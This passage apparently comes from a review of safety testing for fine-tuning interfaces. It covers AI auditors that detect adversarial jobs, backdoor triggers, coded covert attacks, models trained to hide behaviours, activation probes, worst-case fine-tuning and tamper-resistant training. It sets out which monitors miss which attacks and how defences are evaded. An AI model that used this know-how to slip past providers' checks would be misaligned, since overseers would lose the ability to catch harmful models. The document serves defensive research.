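With 100 benign audits, a 1% false positive rate means one false alarm. The 56.2% detection rate comes from flagging every job that scored 9 or more. If the scores were whole numbers, the false alarm must have been a harmless job that scored 9. To avoid it, the provider would have to flag only jobs that scored 10, which would lower the detection rate to 6.2%, from 90 adversarial audits caught to 10.

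The row above it in the table is just as unstable. At a 1% false positive rate, the auditor caught 4.2% without the ability to run code and 52 percentage points more with it. At a 5% false positive rate, the difference was less than one point. A change this large between thresholds is hard to attribute to running code. More likely, a couple of harmless jobs happened to get very high scores in one set of runs.

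A provider that could accept no false alarms would choose a different set of tools in the table, the one that caught 45.3%. But it shouldn't put much weight on that ranking either, because the 100 benign audits cover only five models and replacing one of them could change the order. Even if all 100 audits were independent, one false alarm would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate between 0.2% and 5.4% (a 95% Wilson interval).

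Egler and colleagues got a steadier result by repeating the audit. They ran ten audits of each job, then had another auditor read the ten reports and investigate further. When the auditors could only inspect the data and question the models, this method caught 49.4% with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. A single audit with these tools took several minutes and cost about $1, so ten cost about $10, which is affordable next to the $120 cost of the average fine-tuning job in the study.

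The choice of auditor also mattered. With the same two tools and a 1% false positive rate, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% and Sonnet 4 caught 20.3%. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model, raised few false alarms but couldn't get the adversarial models to show harmful behaviour. The researchers used Sonnet 4 instead of Anthropic's stronger Opus 4 because Opus 4's safeguards made it refuse some of the material. A provider may have to relax an auditor's safeguards so that it can process such material.

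### Results by attack class

With all the tools and a 1% false positive rate, the auditor caught every attack at least some of the time, but some classes of attack were much harder to catch than others.

| Attack class | Result | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based jailbreaks (two models) | The auditor found both and explained how they worked | Reading the data, then testing the model under matching conditions |
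| Hidden trigger | Among the highest average risk scores | Finding the trigger in the data |
| Covert attacks that use a code (two models) | Caught, but less easily for the more complex code | Reading examples, then questioning the model in code |
| Training data that is 1% adversarial | Elusive until the auditor had a summary of all the data | The summary |
| Insecure code | Caught in some audits | Reading the data |
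| Traits passed on through innocuous data | Lowest detection rate | Very little |

Sampling explains the result for the data that was 1% adversarial. If 10 of 1,000 examples are bad, an auditor that reads 20 has an 82% chance of seeing only good ones. Summarising the whole file avoids this problem if the summarising model recognises the bad examples. A file filter wouldn't have solved it, because OpenAI's moderation system flagged about a tenth of the harmless data in that set but none of the adversarial examples.

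The good result for the hidden trigger is probably too optimistic. Egler and colleagues suspect that Sonnet 4's training data described this kind of attack, because earlier research had made the trigger well known. An attacker would presumably choose a more obscure one.

Even some of the auditor's successes at detecting traits passed on through innocuous data were partly luck. When the auditor flagged the model trained on this data, it often did so because it suspected a jailbreak from the wording of the prompts, tried similar wording, and got harmful answers.

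The average detection rate of 56.2% counts all eight attacks equally, but real attackers would choose whichever attack worked best. They can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, an attacker who submitted three jobs would get at least one through 82% of the time. If the provider closed the account after the first detection, the attacker would have to get the first job through, and the chance of that is 44%. The rule for closing accounts therefore matters about as much as a large improvement in the auditor would.

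### Harmless jobs that deserved a second look

Some of the auditor's false positives were reasonable. The Kashmiri model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were incoherent and not very useful. The auditor also flagged the insecure code written for teaching, which someone could use to learn how to exploit software. But it gave the protein model high risk scores because it mistook the training data for false medical information.

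The study labels each job by the customer's intent, so when the auditor flags a well-meant job that weakened the model's refusals, the flag counts as a false positive. A provider that also wants to protect careless customers would consider that flag a success. An interface test should therefore label each trial job both for whether the simulated customer meant harm and for whether the resulting model is safe.

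A better auditor could also produce more false positives of another kind, because with enough attempts it may find a way to make almost any model answer harmfully, including the original. Applying the same effort to the original model provides a useful comparison.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a provider handles 100,000 fine-tuning jobs and 100 of them are adversarial. At the rates Egler and colleagues measured, the auditor would catch about 56 of the 100. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the 99,900 harmless jobs, or 999. Only about 5% of the flags would be right:

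56 / (56 + 999) ≈ 0.05

For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be 0.056%, about 18 times lower. The share of correct flags also depends on how common attacks are. If 1,000 of the 100,000 jobs were adversarial, about 36% would be correct.

Automatically blocking 999 honest customers to stop 56 attackers would not be worthwhile for most everyday harms. A provider can instead have a person review each flag. At 20 minutes each, 1,055 reviews would take one person about nine working weeks, which a large company could easily staff. Auditing all 100,000 jobs would cost about $100,000 at $1 each, or somewhat more with the full set of tools.

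A second automatic check could shorten the list. In the study, the ten-audit version caught 50.7% of adversarial jobs at a 1% false positive rate. If it did as well on the jobs on this list, about 28 adversarial jobs and ten harmless ones would remain. In practice, many more than ten harmless jobs would remain, because a job that looks suspicious to one auditor will often look suspicious to the next. The second check would also miss about half of the adversarial jobs that the first had caught.

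Finding no false alarms in the study doesn't remove the base-rate problem. By the rule of thumb for sampling, no false alarms in 100 audits means only that the true rate is probably below 3%, and 3% of 99,900 harmless jobs is almost 3,000 false alarms. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need to audit about 3,000 harmless jobs without a false alarm. Training that many new models at $120 each would cost $360,000. Providers are in a far better position to run this test than outside researchers, because they already have thousands of past jobs and could audit 3,000 of them for about $3,000 if their privacy terms allow it.

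### Scores that change from run to run

A model's rate of harmful answers, treated as fixed in the arithmetic so far, can change when someone trains the model again on the same data. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. The team, from Canada's National Research Council, fine-tuned two small open-weight models on harmless instruction data and saved 150 checkpoints. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that sets, among other things, the order of the training examples. They then sent each checkpoint 440 harmful requests and recorded the share it fulfilled.

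In the most extreme case, the same data and settings produced a score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. Sending the same requests to the same model again also changed its score, because models usually generate text partly at random. The fine-tuned models varied more than the originals.

Both 0.73 and 0.82 would fail any sensible pass mark, so that difference wouldn't change a provider's decision. A much smaller difference would matter near the pass mark. Suppose a provider sends 440 requests and passes a model that gives harmful answers to at most 5% of them, which is 22. If one seed produces a model with a true rate of 4% and another produces one with a rate of 6%, the first will pass about 88% of the time and the second about 22%, so two customers with identical files could get opposite results.

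A provider can guard against this by setting the pass mark below the rate it is willing to accept. To have at most a 5% chance of passing a model whose true rate is 5%, it could allow no more than 14 harmful answers out of 440. More harmless models would then fail, so it might retest those that narrowly miss the mark. In an interface test, testers should train each important job with several seeds and report the worst result as well as the average.

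Customers may already have noticed inconsistent results. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that GPT-4.1 mini passed OpenAI's check after training on a dataset, then failed after training on the same dataset with the same seed and settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this, but didn't explain the cause. It could have been random variation or a change in the check, and one complaint isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

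Fraser and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's interface. The job log showed a safety evaluation that took 13 minutes. Unlike the open-weight models, the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o mini were safer on average than the original, though their scores varied a lot. The researchers thought OpenAI had added some protection during training or use, but they couldn't tell which, so the result is little evidence of how safe the fine-tuned models would be without it.

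Refusal rates also missed how abusive the remaining answers were. One fine-tuned GPT-4o mini refused most requests for hateful or threatening text, but some of its few answers were more abusive than anything the original model had written. Refusal rates and the severity of answers can therefore lead to different conclusions about which model is safer.

### Screening data for the damage it will do

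*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, a UK AI Security Institute paper by Davies, Winsor and colleagues, found that checking training examples or answers one at a time has a fundamental limit, because each can be harmless on its own. Providers also need to check each fine-tuning job as a whole.

This applies to accidents as well as attacks. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an experiment by He and colleagues in which fine-tuning on the 100 most damaging examples from a harmless dataset raised the attack success rate above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Standard toxicity filters and AI judges often miss such examples.

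Newer methods try to predict how an example will affect the model instead of judging how it reads. *DataShield* (2026) ranks training examples by how far they push the model's internal state towards compliance. Models trained on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples were even safer than the original models on several benchmarks. This seems to conflict with the experiments by Guo and colleagues, in which training on even the mildest harmless examples broke refusals. Both findings could be true for different models and datasets, so a provider would have to test such a filter on its own models before relying on it.

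*Alignment Forecasting* studies the harder question of whether a dataset will cause a particular kind of misbehaviour, such as deception or flattery, in a particular model. Its benchmark has more than 5,000 such questions. Leading models that only read 100 training examples and gave a probability did little better than chance. On a set where half the answers were yes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. Both were strong models in 2026, so better general ability hasn't been enough to solve this problem.

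A more structured method did better, with an accuracy of 69.7%. An AI auditor searched the dataset for bad patterns, and a simple statistical model combined the auditor's ratings with how often each kind of misbehaviour usually appears. The AUROC was 0.801, meaning that the method would rate a dataset that caused the misbehaviour as riskier than one that didn't about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The method is too inaccurate for blocking customers but could help a provider decide which jobs need a full audit.

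The researchers also used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from ordinary conversation data that had passed OpenAI's filter. Models trained on the remaining data gave fewer misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions. But deleting the same number of examples at random sometimes worked just as well, and the improvement was within the margin of error in realistic conversations with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1.

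### Auditing without the training data

An auditor can't always use the data to decide what to ask, because the data may look innocent or nobody may have kept them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this harder case in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or excessive deference to users, and trained the models not to confess. An auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then investigated each one and made up to ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

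The auditor found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of its investigations when it could only chat with the model. The best extra tool, which used another model to write varied opening texts for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's internal state did worse than this tool, and one cut the success rate to 22.3%. Some tools revealed useful evidence that the auditor then ignored or misread, so a tool that performs well by itself may not help an auditor.

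Different tools also helped find different problems. With a tool that ran long simulated conversations, the auditor recognised excessive deference in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17, but recognised an unusual concern with animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. A provider that chose the tool with the best average results could therefore become worse at finding a behaviour it used to catch.

How the researchers trained the hidden behaviour made an even bigger difference. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations, and the gain largely disappeared when the researchers had also trained the model more thoroughly against confessing. Fine-tuning customers usually upload example conversations, so the lower success rates are probably more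 relevant.

These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Egler and colleagues. Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour and the auditor knew it, so the study has no false positive rate. The auditor was also allowed ten guesses, which is generous. No one seems to have repeated the test by Egler and colleagues with the strongest models of late 2026, so 56.2% may well underestimate what an auditor could now achieve. A repeat would also need new attacks, since later models may have been trained on descriptions of the old ones.

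### Comparing the weights and activations

A provider can also look for changes inside the model without having to guess which question would reveal them. According to Li and colleagues, detection usually becomes more limited as the defender's access shrinks from full weights to final text alone. That favours the provider over most outside testers, who see only text.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activations, the numbers they compute internally while processing text, before and after narrow fine-tuning. An AI agent could work out from the differences what the training had been for.

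*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) used a similar comparison to look for harmful medical advice mixed into harmless training data. In the main experiment, the comparison perfectly separated contaminated models from clean ones even when only 1% of the data was harmful. A test based on the model's answers detected contamination only when the share reached 7.5%. The comparison did not flag fine-tuning on a harmless change of style.

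The gap between the two methods may be smaller than it looks, because the test of the models' answers used only 30 prompts. A model that gives harmful answers 2% of the time would give none in 55% of such tests. The models were also small, with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters. The AUROC fell to about 0.82 on one of them, and it was 0.82 to 0.86 when training changed only a small add-on to the weights. Parekh set the alarm to go off for fewer than 2.5% of clean models, which could still mean up to 2,500 false alarms in 100,000 harmless jobs.

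Other researchers have tried to read hidden triggers directly from the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that ranked part of the trigger first among its candidates for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoored models, without running them. Ordinary tests don't help with such triggers, however many are run. But the method needed a few clean fine-tuned models for comparison, and it wrongly flagged two of six clean models trained with different settings until Khilar rescaled the scores. A provider's customers often choose different settings, so an interface test should include harmless jobs across the full range. Khilar also cites an earlier scanner that does run the model and detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives.

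Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several of these methods on the same backdoored models. The best method ranked a word that revealed the hidden behaviour among its top ten candidates in 11 of 12 settings. However, the researchers knew which word to look for, whereas an auditor would have to recognise it among unrelated ones. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, and found that two results that had looked like detections reflected ordinary fine-tuning.

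Both studies used small models (at most a few billion parameters), and in both, an attacker who knew the method could defeat it. Petrowitsch and colleagues found no single method that held up against every form of evasion they tried. A provider would have to combine several methods, and keeping the details private would make evasion harder.

### Monitoring once the model is in use

Monitoring has a big advantage over testing in advance. An attacker who has planted a trigger or taught the model a code must eventually use it to get a harmful answer, and the provider then sees a request made under the condition its tests missed. The monitor still has to recognise the request or the answer as harmful.

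*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tested how well different monitors catch coded requests to fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B. OpenAI's standard moderation system caught almost none of them. A leading Claude model told to look for coded messages caught every request in five of the seven codes, but only 81% in another and 46% in the last. Probes, small classifiers that read the tuned model's activations, caught 97% to 100% of the requests in every code, including one from a family of codes that the probes hadn't seen in training.

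The probes need little enough compute to run on every request. They may be able to detect harm in the model's activations because the model has to decode a request to answer it in the same code. But the researchers didn't test the probes against attackers trying to fool them. Probes trained only on plain text did much worse, so the provider needs examples of at least some coded requests from its own red-teaming.

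Partway through Fraser and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o mini, OpenAI warned them that it had flagged their account for political campaigning. Ten benchmark questions that asked the model to promote political beliefs almost certainly triggered the warning. The researchers couldn't resolve the matter in time, so they dropped those questions and continued with the other 430. The warning shows that OpenAI was monitoring at least some use of the service. Oddly, it flagged the account for campaigning while the researchers were also asking about terrorism and other crimes, though the model refused many of those requests.

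### Which failures each layer catches

The evidence supports using each layer of protection for a different purpose. "Reliably" here means reliably in the published experiments, few of which included attackers who had adapted to the check.

| Layer | Catches most reliably | Often misses or remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for harmful text in the data | Openly harmful files like those it already knows | Covert attacks, harmless data that weakens refusals, inherited traits |
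| Fixed benchmark on the finished model | A general loss of refusals | Rare failures, hidden triggers, covert attacks |
| AI auditor with the data and both models | Prompt-based jailbreaks and triggers that are visible in the data | Inherited traits and unfamiliar attacks |
| Comparison of weights or activations | Planted behaviour in small models | Attackers who know the method, and the largest models |
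| Probes on requests in use | Coded harmful requests | Attackers who adapt to the probes, and flawed advice that looks ordinary |

If two layers each miss half of all adversarial jobs, together they could miss anywhere from none to half of them, and a quarter if their misses are independent. None of these detection studies measured how much the layers' misses overlap on a live service. An interface test could measure this by running each trial job through every layer, even after a check has flagged it.

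## Experiments that remove safeguards to measure the worst case

Even the best set of tools in the audit by Egler and colleagues missed 44% of adversarial jobs at a 1% false positive rate. A provider can respond by improving its checks, or it can assume that they will fail and test whether the model could then help someone cause severe harm. In this test, called worst-case fine-tuning, the developer deliberately removes the model's safeguards, may also train it for dangerous tasks, and measures what the resulting model can do. The developer usually has more money and skill than a real attacker would.

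### The argument and its premises

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Here it would conclude that the model couldn't substantially help anyone cause severe harm, even with every safeguard removed. This conclusion depends on five premises.

| Premise | Weak point |
|---|---|
| The developer has tested for every severe harm the model could plausibly enable | Nobody tests for a harm that nobody has thought of |
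| The developer's version is at least as dangerous as any that an attacker could make | An attacker may have better data, better tools or more time |
| The tests measure the ability to cause real harm | Most tests are exams or exercises |
| The danger threshold is in the right place, and the developer set it before seeing the results | Outsiders can't check a threshold that the developer keeps secret |
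| The result will stay true for as long as people can use the model | New tools and training methods can make an old model more capable |

Developers sometimes also argue that a release makes little difference because equally capable models are already available. This argument concerns marginal risk, the risk that one release adds. Its weakness is that the small risks from ten releases could add up to a large one.

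### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI used both arguments when it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that developers had usually tested only whether the released model refused unsafe requests, although a determined attacker would modify the model first. The researchers wanted to know how capable gpt-oss could become, and whether it would then be more dangerous than the models people could already use.

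The researchers imagined a technically skilled attacker who could gather specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained the model until it refused almost nothing, with little loss of general ability. They then trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from the threshold and that fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

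Most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for the steps where an amateur would get stuck. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports most of the human scores used for comparison.

| Test | Human score | Version trained for biology |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% (experts) | Above |
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | 63% (80th-percentile expert) | Above |
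| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% (experts' consensus) | Below |
| Errors in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below |

The first row shows why testing only the released model can mislead. That model scored zero on the long written answers because it refused all of them. After its refusals were removed and it was given some extra training, it did better than the experts.

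Wallace and colleagues also compared the biology version with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below its High threshold for dangerous capability. The biology version beat o3 by one point on practical knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the biology version did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model.

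Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open-weight models that they hadn't fine-tuned, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. Even so, on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did before fine-tuning. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier.

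Fine-tuning achieved much less in cybersecurity. The tests included hacking puzzles from competitions and five simulated networks to break into. Training raised the score on the professional puzzles slightly, within the margin of error, and left it three points below o3's. No model broke into any of the simulated networks without hints. Allowing more attempts helped with the puzzles, but the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching code on a private machine could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

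The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. These are general faults that have little to do with hacking, so the cybersecurity result may go out of date quickly. A later model without them could score much higher with no special training.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either area. The results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

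### What outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: SecureBio, METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) and Daniel Kang, one of the researchers who first removed GPT-4's refusals by fine-tuning. The reviewers got an early draft, unpublished details and an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. They didn't repeat the experiment. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to do so.

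The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked as urgent. It added training data closer to the laboratory tests, replaced an outdated virology test and tried stronger tools. It also added TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures the model couldn't have seen online, and separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by inability. These changes strengthened the second and third premises, about the strength of the attack and the quality of the tests. OpenAI declined to allow repeated attempts on every test because it expected little gain.

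The fourth premise, about the threshold, remained weak. According to METR (2025), which made 17 of the recommendations, o3 had already beaten the experts on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures, so a great deal depended on that one test. METR therefore asked for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds internally in advance, but it didn't share them, so outsiders can't tell how far the fine-tuned model fell short of the threshold for biology.

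METR disclosed that OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days and didn't ask METR to judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication and had METR remove one reference to an unpublished draft, but METR says its conclusions didn't change.

The review also excluded some realistic ways for the second premise to fail. For example, a well-funded biology company might retrain gpt-oss for its own research and publish the new weights. Someone with bad intentions could then start from the company's model without needing its data or money. METR says this scenario was out of scope.

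### Tests in 2026

At least one other developer tested its model with refusals removed before release in 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the developers of Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, tested each release candidate by hand, with and without its refusals, for malicious uses including weapons and disinformation. They tested in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. The lead for safety and security then recommended whether to release the model. Outside evaluators also had early access.

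Unlike OpenAI's method, removing refusals alone doesn't measure what an attacker could teach the model. But it is much cheaper, so a small developer can do it for every release candidate.

Other researchers have worked on the third premise by bringing tests closer to real harm. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), 527 people without specialist knowledge wrote attack plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 67 experts graded the plans. This kind of trial measures what amateurs produce, which an exam of the model's knowledge does not. It is still far from showing that anyone could carry out the plans.

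Giving amateurs a model that has undergone worst-case fine-tuning would combine the two methods and provide stronger evidence. It would also be expensive and still leave out some attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that automated tests, expert red-teaming and trials with amateurs each assume a different kind of attacker. A trial with 527 amateurs would reveal little about what the model could do for a small team of trained biologists.

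### From open weights to a fine-tuning interface

A customer of a fine-tuning interface has much less control over training than the attacker in OpenAI's experiment, and usually much less computing power. Fine-tuning jobs in the study by Egler and colleagues cost $120 on average, so an attacker with $1 million could buy more than 8,000 of them, enough that even a provider with lax monitoring should notice.

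Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the provider can also withdraw access after something goes wrong, though it can't take back answers the model has already given. Stopping an attacker after a week may be enough to prevent a harm that needs months of help, such as developing a weapon, but it does much less good if the attacker needed only one answer.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, allows higher risk thresholds for closed models because built-in safeguards and restricted access can reduce the risk. That is reasonable as long as those safeguards work. A provider that wants to use the higher threshold for a fine-tuning interface should first measure how much misuse its data screening, job checks and monitoring would stop.

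The model behind an interface may also be far more capable than an open-weight one. On OpenAI's biology tests, o3 did better overall without specialist training than gpt-oss did with it. By July 2025, OpenAI was treating another closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability in biology and chemistry. A reassuring result for gpt-oss therefore can't justify opening an interface to a stronger model.

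Limited computing power may also protect less than it seems. Wallace and colleagues found that most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a web browser. Removing refusals through an interface has cost researchers between a few cents and a few hundred dollars, and a customer can connect a tuned model to a browser without the provider's help. If the same pattern holds for stronger models, an ordinary customer could get much of the benefit of OpenAI's attack for a tiny fraction of the price.

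While preparing the gpt-oss experiments, OpenAI applied part of this method to o4-mini, the model it offered customers for reinforcement fine-tuning, by removing its refusals. In biology, o4-mini then performed about as well as gpt-oss. This is some evidence that customers couldn't have turned o4-mini into a High-capability model just by removing its refusals, although OpenAI used the result to study training data and didn't present it as a test of the interface.

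A provider could plan such a test in two stages. First, its own staff would fine-tune the model with every method they have. If the resulting model stays below the threshold, customers with fewer methods are very unlikely to exceed it. If it doesn't, red-teamers would try again using only what a customer can upload and pay for. If that model also exceeds the threshold, only safeguards and restrictions on access would prevent customers from causing severe harm.

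### Training meant to resist tampering

Some researchers hope to train models whose refusals survive later fine-tuning. This would be especially useful for open-weight models, because the developer cannot intervene after release. It could also help an interface provider, who could train the protected model once and use it for every customer.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had been through this kind of training. They used nine kinds of tampering, including harmless fine-tuning, harmful fine-tuning and direct changes to a model's internal activity. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that did the most damage. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, using the same criteria as Murphy and colleagues.

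They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge exam. Without this rule, an attacker could appear to succeed by producing a model that complies with every request but has lost most of its knowledge. In one case, unrestricted training cut a model's exam score from 59% to 18%.

For every model, including the five with special protection, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. Jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models. Most of the tests used models with up to 8 billion parameters, but models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters were similarly vulnerable in smaller trials.

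A defence called TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the protected model got only about 18% on the knowledge exam before any attack, compared with about 45% for the original. Another defence, CRL, kept the model's knowledge and reduced the average damage from harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. The average for malicious attacks stayed at 0.85, so CRL might help only with customers who cause damage by accident.

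Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, which is closer to what a customer might get past a provider's filter. Some defences worked well once tuned against this attack. One called Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but another's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, the same defences left scores of at least 0.82. Tamper resistance may therefore be worth having behind an interface that limits harmful data and training length, even though it does little to protect open weights.

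### Protection that fades during training

Developers have often reported that these defences withstand thousands of training steps. According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, independent red-teamers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred. To look for a reason for this gap, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) examined how 15 defences represent the attacker in *A Few Steps Further*.

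Several of them simulate an attack while the developer is still training the model. In simplified form, the developer minimises

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λR(θ′)

where θ stands for the model's weights and L_align is low when the model is both safe and useful. The weights after a short simulated attack are θ′, and R is a penalty for unwanted behaviour at that point, such as complying with harmful requests. The constant λ sets how much the penalty counts. The developer can simulate only so many steps, and after release nothing keeps the attacker within that range. Other defences protect the model against changes to its weights up to a certain size, and a long enough attack can exceed that too.

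To see whether protection fades in practice, Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences separately to each of four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned every protected model, and an unprotected copy of each original, on harmful data at three learning rates, for a total of 84 runs, 72 of them on protected models. Each run lasted 3,375 steps, and the researchers measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points.

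All 72 protected models were more harmful at the end than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 on the scale from 0 to 1 but ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, so the defences were less uniformly weak than the count suggests. Comparing the protected models with the unprotected copies is more informative. On Llama 3.1, at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference after three passes through the data. The six protected models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one ended at 0.528.

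One combination of defence and model held up. A defence called VAA, applied to the model Zephyr, kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout, at every learning rate. But the protected model was weaker from the start, scoring 0.425 on general ability compared with 0.664 for the original. In some other runs, the attack raised harmfulness but also damaged the model. With VAA on Qwen3, for instance, general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255 as harmfulness rose.

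Zloczower and colleagues used one harmful dataset and a single run for each combination, so the exact figures could change with other data or another seed. They also can't tell whether VAA would have protected Zephyr for longer than three passes. The overall pattern is more reliable because it appeared with all six defences and all four models.

A test that stops early can make a defence look stronger than it is. If red-teamers train for 100 steps and see little harm, the defence may have worked, or it may only have delayed the damage. Researchers who study adversarial attacks have long checked for this by doubling the length of the attack and seeing whether it succeeds more often. If it does, the original attack was too short to measure the worst case.

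Measuring harmfulness only at the end of fine-tuning can miss the worst case. On Qwen3 with VAA, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, so an attacker would have done better to stop sooner. Testers should save checkpoints during fine-tuning and record the most harmful one that is still useful.

An interface provider has an advantage here because it decides how long customers may train. It can test a defence up to the largest file and the most passes it allows, then refuse jobs that exceed either limit. If customers can fine-tune a tuned model again, the tests should also cover a series of jobs, since several short ones could add up to a long attack.

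### Newer defences

The natural response is to simulate a longer attack. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, a method that does this with less compute. It runs a long simulated attack, records the total change in the weights as δ, and reuses that change for many training steps. The model learns to give safe answers both at its current weights, θ, and at θ + δ.

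The results depended heavily on the attacker's data. In the main tests, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, attacks using one harmful dataset succeeded 18.2% of the time against PATCHER and 56.0% against the next best method. With another dataset, the rates were 71.4% and 76.1%. A provider that tested only the first dataset would overestimate how well PATCHER works.

Other designs use the provider's control over training. *Antibody* prepares the model in advance so that harmful-looking examples change its weights only slightly, then counts those examples less during a customer's job. In its experiments, the combination reduced the damage from mixed data and improved performance on the customer's own task. A customer of an interface can't skip the second step, as someone who has downloaded the weights could.

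*Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes protecting a small set of weights that matter most for safety, for example by freezing or encrypting them, while leaving the rest open to training. The threat model excludes attackers who delete, replace or separately retrain the protected weights. This is a major limitation for a downloaded model, but it would hardly matter for a fine-tuning interface, because customers have no direct access to the weights.

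Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model during training, so that there is less to recover later. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved the text from several other biology sources. It found no clear effect on biology scores when it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction. Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, reports that in models built specifically for biology, knowledge that developers tried to filter out can persist in the hidden layers and be recovered with common techniques.

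### Whether lost refusals matter

These failures might not worry a sceptic, because it hardly matters whether a model refuses to help build a weapon if it can't help anyway. A 2026 commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, partly agrees. It argues that a model's capability sets the upper limit of the threat, and that its willingness to help matters only within that limit.

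This is a good argument about severe harm, and the gpt-oss tests support it for one model in 2025, but it is weak for everyday harm. A model needs no rare expertise to write threats, encourage self-harm or draft a fraudulent email. The job check would therefore still be necessary after a reassuring worst-case result, because the pest-control firm's chatbot could still tell a visitor how to poison a neighbour's dog.

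The limit also rises with each generation of models. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach High capability. They wanted developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far isn't evidence that open-weight models are safe.

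For some models, the sceptic's premise may already be false. In the trial with 527 amateurs, follow-up tests found that the model "no longer exceeded" the danger thresholds after the developer had added mitigations, which implies that it had exceeded at least one before. If those mitigations were mainly trained refusals, a customer who could fine-tune the model might be able to remove them.

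## Evidence from after release on whether testing reduces harm

Testing a fine-tuning interface prevents harm only if the company fixes the flaws found or limits access, the fix keeps working, and the people it stops don't get the same help elsewhere. There is strong evidence that tests find flaws, but weaker evidence that these conditions are met.

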